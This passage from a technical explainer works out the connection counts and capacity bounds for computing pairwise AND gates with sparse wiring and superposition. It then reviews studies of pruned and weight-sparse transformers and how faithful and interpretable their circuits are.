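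The total number of connections must be at least about m√d, or 50,000 in this example. Halving the fan-in requires four times as many neurons and therefore twice as many connections.

Covering every pair is necessary but not sufficient. A single neuron that reads all 1,000 features covers every pair, but it can't compute 499,500 different gates. Suppose one neuron is the only shared reader of A and B, and also of A and C. The readout for "A and B" needs an interaction near 1 for A and B and near 0 for A and C, while the readout for "A and C" needs the reverse. But both interactions come from the same neuron, so their ratio is the same for every readout. If errors are at most ε, the interaction that should be 0 can be up to 4ε, and the one that should be 1 must be at least 1 − 4ε. Both readouts can meet these bounds only if 4ε is at least 1 − 4ε, so at least one of the two gates has an error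 of at least 1/8.

The same holds for any two pairs that depend on one neuron. To keep errors below 1/8, a layer of 2,500 neurons can have at most 2,500 pairs with a single shared reader, and every other pair needs at least two. This raises the minimum fan-in from 21 to 29. Beyond that point, extra shared readers mainly reduce the noise, as explained in the section on density.

### Second layers and superposed inputs

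The 1/4 limit applies to a linear readout of one layer. A threshold on the readout avoids the limit, because x + y exceeds 3/2 only when both features are on. But that threshold is a neuron in a second layer, and it receives both features through the readout.

In a deeper network, x and y can reach the same neuron in any layer, not just the first. If every neuron reads five inputs, a neuron in the second layer can depend on 25 features, which is enough for 2,500 neurons to cover all 499,500 pairs. With a fan-in of 2, a neuron in the fifth layer can depend on 32 features. These neurons receive mixtures of features, so covering a pair again does not guarantee an accurate gate for it. For a short list of gates, though, the network can carry x and y forward until one neuron reads both, so it can make up for missing connections in one layer by using more layers.

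A single layer can avoid this limit if its inputs are in superposition, because each coordinate a neuron connects to then carries several features. If 1,000 features share 250 coordinates and each feature uses ten, every coordinate carries about 40 features. A neuron with one nonzero weight then responds to about 40 features, more than the fan-in of 21 that coverage requires. If the feature directions are dense, it responds to all 1,000, as in the section on stacking layers.

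### How many gates a set of weights can specify

A second limit concerns chosen lists of gates and holds at any depth. It comes from the lower bound of Adler and Shavit, whose proof treats the network's parameters as a message. Take a list of m′ different pairs and test the network on m′ inputs, each with only the two features of one pair on. Exactly one gate should be true on each input, and its position in the output reveals where that pair stands in the list. Anyone who has the parameters can therefore recover the order of the whole list. There are m′! possible orders, so a network design that can realise any of them needs about

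log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ · (log₂ m′ − 1.44)

bits of parameters for almost every order. For 1,000 gates this is about 8,500 bits. The network may also make mistakes. If it is wrong on up to a tenth of the test inputs, the bound for 1,000 gates is still about 6,600 bits.

The proof assumes nothing about the activation function, the wiring or whether the network uses superposition. Its main condition is that one design must handle every list, so the bound does not limit any particular list. The bound also depends on the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter and the network makes no errors, the bound becomes m′ · log₂(m(m − 1)/(2m′)) bits, which is zero when the list contains every pair. With errors on a small share of inputs, Adler and Shavit prove a bound of order m′ for unordered lists that contain at most half of all pairs.

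Readout weights count as parameters if they change from one list of gates to another. In a universal AND layer of 2,500 neurons, each with a fan-in of 100, the positions of the input connections hold only about 1.2 million bits. Listing all 499,500 gates in an arbitrary order takes 8.7 million bits. These figures are consistent because the wiring is the same for every order and the readout weights hold the rest of the information.

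To turn the bound into a limit on connections, count the bits in a sparse weight matrix. If C of the possible weights are nonzero, a share p of the total, their positions alone hold about C · (log₂(1/p) + 1.44) bits. With b bits for the value of each weight, the matrix holds about

C · (log₂(1/p) + 1.44 + b).

The table applies this to a single square matrix, with one bit for the sign of each nonzero weight. In the dense case, every position is nonzero, so only the signs carry information.

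| Neurons | Fan-in | Nonzero weights | Bits | Most gates | Gates per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million | 4.8 million | 480 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 5.0 million | 300,000 | 30 |
| 40,000 | 12.5 | 500,000 | 7.0 million | 410,000 | 10 |

Removing 99.5% of the weights reduces their number by a factor of 200 but the maximum number of gates by only a factor of 16, because the positions of the remaining weights also carry information. In both sparse cases, the number of gates per neuron is at most about the fan-in. This holds generally for weights with few bits, because specifying a connection's position takes about as many bits as specifying a gate's place in the list. Each additional layer has its own weights and raises the limit accordingly.

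Sparse wiring therefore limits how much superposition a network can use, but a fan-in of 50 still allows some. The known constructions are well below this limit. In the channel construction, a gate takes two input connections at each of its c neurons, so a layer with basis-aligned input has about one gate per neuron for every 2c connections into each neuron. With channels of 25 neurons, a fan-in of 50 gives about one gate per neuron.

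### What superposition costs in connections

Superposition reduces the number of neurons needed, but not necessarily the number of connections. The next table compares two ways to compute every pairwise AND of 1,000 features. The first gives each pair its own neuron. The second uses 2,500 neurons that each take 100 features as input, so on average 25 neurons receive both features in a pair.

| | One neuron per pair | 2,500 shared neurons |
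|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 499,500 | 2,500 |
| Input weights | 999,000 | 250,000 |
| Readout weights | 499,500 | about 12.5 million |
| All weights | about 1.5 million | about 12.7 million |
| Sum of squared weights | about 1.5 million | about 270,000 |

The shared layer needs a quarter as many input weights but 25 times as many readout weights, because each gate averages over its 25 readers. With three active features, the other design is exact, while the shared layer's largest expected error is 0.1 even with the best constant term.

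A penalty that counts only nonzero input weights favours sharing, but one that counts all nonzero weights favours separate neurons by a factor of more than eight. A penalty on squared weights, such as weight decay, also favours sharing, as the table's last row shows.

Most networks would need only some of the gates. A gate with its own neuron takes three weights, two for input and one for the readout. A gate in the shared layer takes 25 readout weights, on top of the 250,000 input weights that all the gates share. Sharing among 25 readers therefore takes more weights in total for any number of gates. Counting only input weights, sharing takes fewer once the network needs more than 125,000 gates. Sharing could reduce the total if each gate used only two readers, but then one unrelated active feature at either reader would cause an error of 1/2.

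### Deleting connections from a finished layer

The damage from deleting connections also depends on whether the other weights are adjusted afterwards. The layer from the earlier sections has 10,000 neurons, 1,000 features, a density of 0.05 and about 25 shared readers per pair of features. If connections are deleted at random until a fraction k remains, and the biases and readouts are left unchanged, each shared reader of features x and y keeps both of its connections to them with probability k². The readout of x AND y therefore falls from 1 to about k² when only x and y are on.

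| Connections kept | Old readout of a true AND | Shared readers left | Pairs with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 6.25 | about 960 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 1.6 | about 105,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.25 | about 389,000 |

With half the connections removed, a threshold at 1/2 would miss almost every true AND. Multiplying all the readouts by four corrects the average, but a scatter of about 0.35 remains because the number of surviving readers varies from pair to pair.

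Refitting the readouts works much better, because most of the apparent damage came from using the old readouts on a changed layer. Averaging only over the neurons that still read both features restores the reading of 1 for nearly every pair. The exceptions are the 960 or so pairs with no neuron that reads both, for which no readout can bring the error below 1/4. With four active features, only one of which belongs to the pair, the expected error falls from 0.15 to 0.075 because each neuron now reads fewer unrelated features, but the scatter rises from 0.08 to 0.11.

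In practice, people usually delete the weights that seem least important and then train the rest further. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes a network's computation simpler. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights of an image classifier (a vision transformer) and retrained it. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original at 70% and fell by about 20 points at 90%. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang then searched for a small circuit, which is a set of nodes (neurons and other activations) that reproduces the network's decisions about that class when all other nodes are fixed at their average values.

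The circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, roughly in line with the deletions. But when Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their networks equally well, those from the pruned networks had slightly more nodes. The original circuits averaged 15% of all nodes, and the pruned networks' circuits used 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. Relative to their size, the circuits for different classes overlapped as much as before, and slightly more at 90% deletion, so deleting connections had not led the network to use separate nodes for separate classes.

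However, the deletions did harm individual classes. In a network pruned to 70% without retraining, restoring the deleted weights inside a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, summed over classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less, so the damage can depend more on which connections are removed than on how many.

### Training under a weight limit

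Training under a weight limit can select a network's connections, and the designer can add neurons without adding weights. Suppose a layer with 1,000 features may have 500,000 input weights. With 10,000 neurons wired at random, about 25 neurons are connected to both features in any given pair. With 40,000 neurons, a pair typically has about six such neurons, though about 960 pairs have none. With 250,000 neurons, each neuron has only two inputs, so the layer can compute 250,000 chosen ANDs exactly but cannot compute the other 249,500.

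Under a fixed weight limit, adding neurons thus makes the network compute about half of the gates exactly instead of all of them approximately. This is worthwhile if the network needs only certain gates and training can find them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in this way at OpenAI. They wanted models whose computations people could follow, and regarded superposition as one likely reason ordinary models are so hard to understand. They argued that if a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (the coordinates of the residual stream), the model is less likely to spread a concept over several channels or use more neurons than it needs.

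The models were similar to GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the program set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It kept more weights at first and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Biases and word embeddings were pruned in the same way, but one table of word-pair frequencies stayed dense. Activations were mildly sparse, with one in four nonzero.

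To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, with every other node fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

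Reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the model better. Gao and colleagues point out that the larger model is more expressive because its nonzero weights have more possible positions. The same effect raised the maximum number of gates from 300,000 to 410,000 in the counting table.

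The cost table supports their argument under the conditions they chose. Their limit covers the weights that write a neuron's output as well as those that read its input, so the readouts that sharing requires count toward it. Adding neurons while keeping the number of weights fixed also makes it easier to use separate neurons. A limit on input weights alone, or a penalty on squared weights, could have favored sharing instead.

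Even so, the limit does not rule out superposition. The training was meant to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, and by the counting argument a fan-in of four can still allow more gates than neurons. The models also had thousands of channels. If a task requires more functions than a model has neurons, the model must either share neurons between functions or drop some functions, and a weight limit alone does not determine which.

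The limit does prevent such a model from computing every pairwise AND of its channels in one layer. With 2,048 channels and four times as many neurons, the usual ratio in GPT-2, neurons that read four channels each could cover at most 2.3% of the pairs. A language model presumably doesn't need to compute most of the other ANDs.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was also difficult, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

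### What smaller circuits measure

A small circuit shows that a few nodes are enough for one task, but those nodes may also be used for other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes, but not all, responded to a single concept across all their training text. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition across a few nodes might be advantageous, or that much wider models might remove it.

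In a later forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that sparse weights imply sparse circuits if the neurons and channels are themselves the features. In his view, the method's advantage is that the connections are then certain to be sparse, with no weights that exist only because of interference. If features still share channels, a zero weight does not rule out a connection between two features, as the example with 250 coordinates showed.

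Circuits could also become smaller for a reason that has little to do with superposition. Shi and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several features even when the feature directions are exactly orthogonal, if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Reading such a feature takes many weights, instead of the one needed when a feature has its own channel. A weight limit therefore rewards a model for lining up its features with its channels, even if it had no superposition to begin with. The 16-fold difference does not show how much each effect contributes.

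Edge counts can also mislead, because they fall automatically when most weights are zero. This happened in Zhang's pruned networks, where circuits lost weights but not nodes. A replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), suggests that circuits in models trained to be sparse can have fewer nodes too. Sparse models had smaller circuits by node count on two of three language tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

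Drori also showed that the search can find circuits that misrepresent the model. In one deliberately meaningless task, the circuit was given a prompt such as "when Rita was at the store" and had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about ten nodes.

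In another test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, in which the model had to predict the pronoun for the person named first. The resulting circuit often used only the second name and predicted the opposite pronoun. It failed on sentences with two names of the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

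Part of the problem is a normalisation step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most nodes shrinks the activations, and this step amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori prevented the extra amplification, the circuits became much larger. Zhang also limited it, after finding that it made the circuits of heavily pruned networks look smaller than they were. Drori's circuits may be less faithful than the original ones, because he set removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages. He concludes that the search method is flawed, and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

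Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to measuring shared use because they did not start from a task. They set a single weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text. Restoring the weight where the rule applied also had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%.

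| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Drori, sparse, short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, same architecture and text | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 0.4% |

A weight that served several unrelated functions would rarely fit one short rule, so the difference suggests that sparse models share weights between functions less. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they differ only in the weight limit. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule either. Some have effects too small to measure well, and others may have a function that the method cannot describe. Even among the weights with large effects, only about a quarter had a reliable rule.

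Limiting activations can also produce specialised neurons, without removing any connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights of a small language model dense but allowed at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe what activates it and then predict from that description whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model of similar ability and 67% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Extra neurons alone were therefore not enough to produce this specialisation.

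When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to reproduce one of these sparse layers, each neuron in the dense layer combined the functions of about 150 of the original neurons. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when described with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. A model with dense weights can therefore still have circuits that use few neurons.
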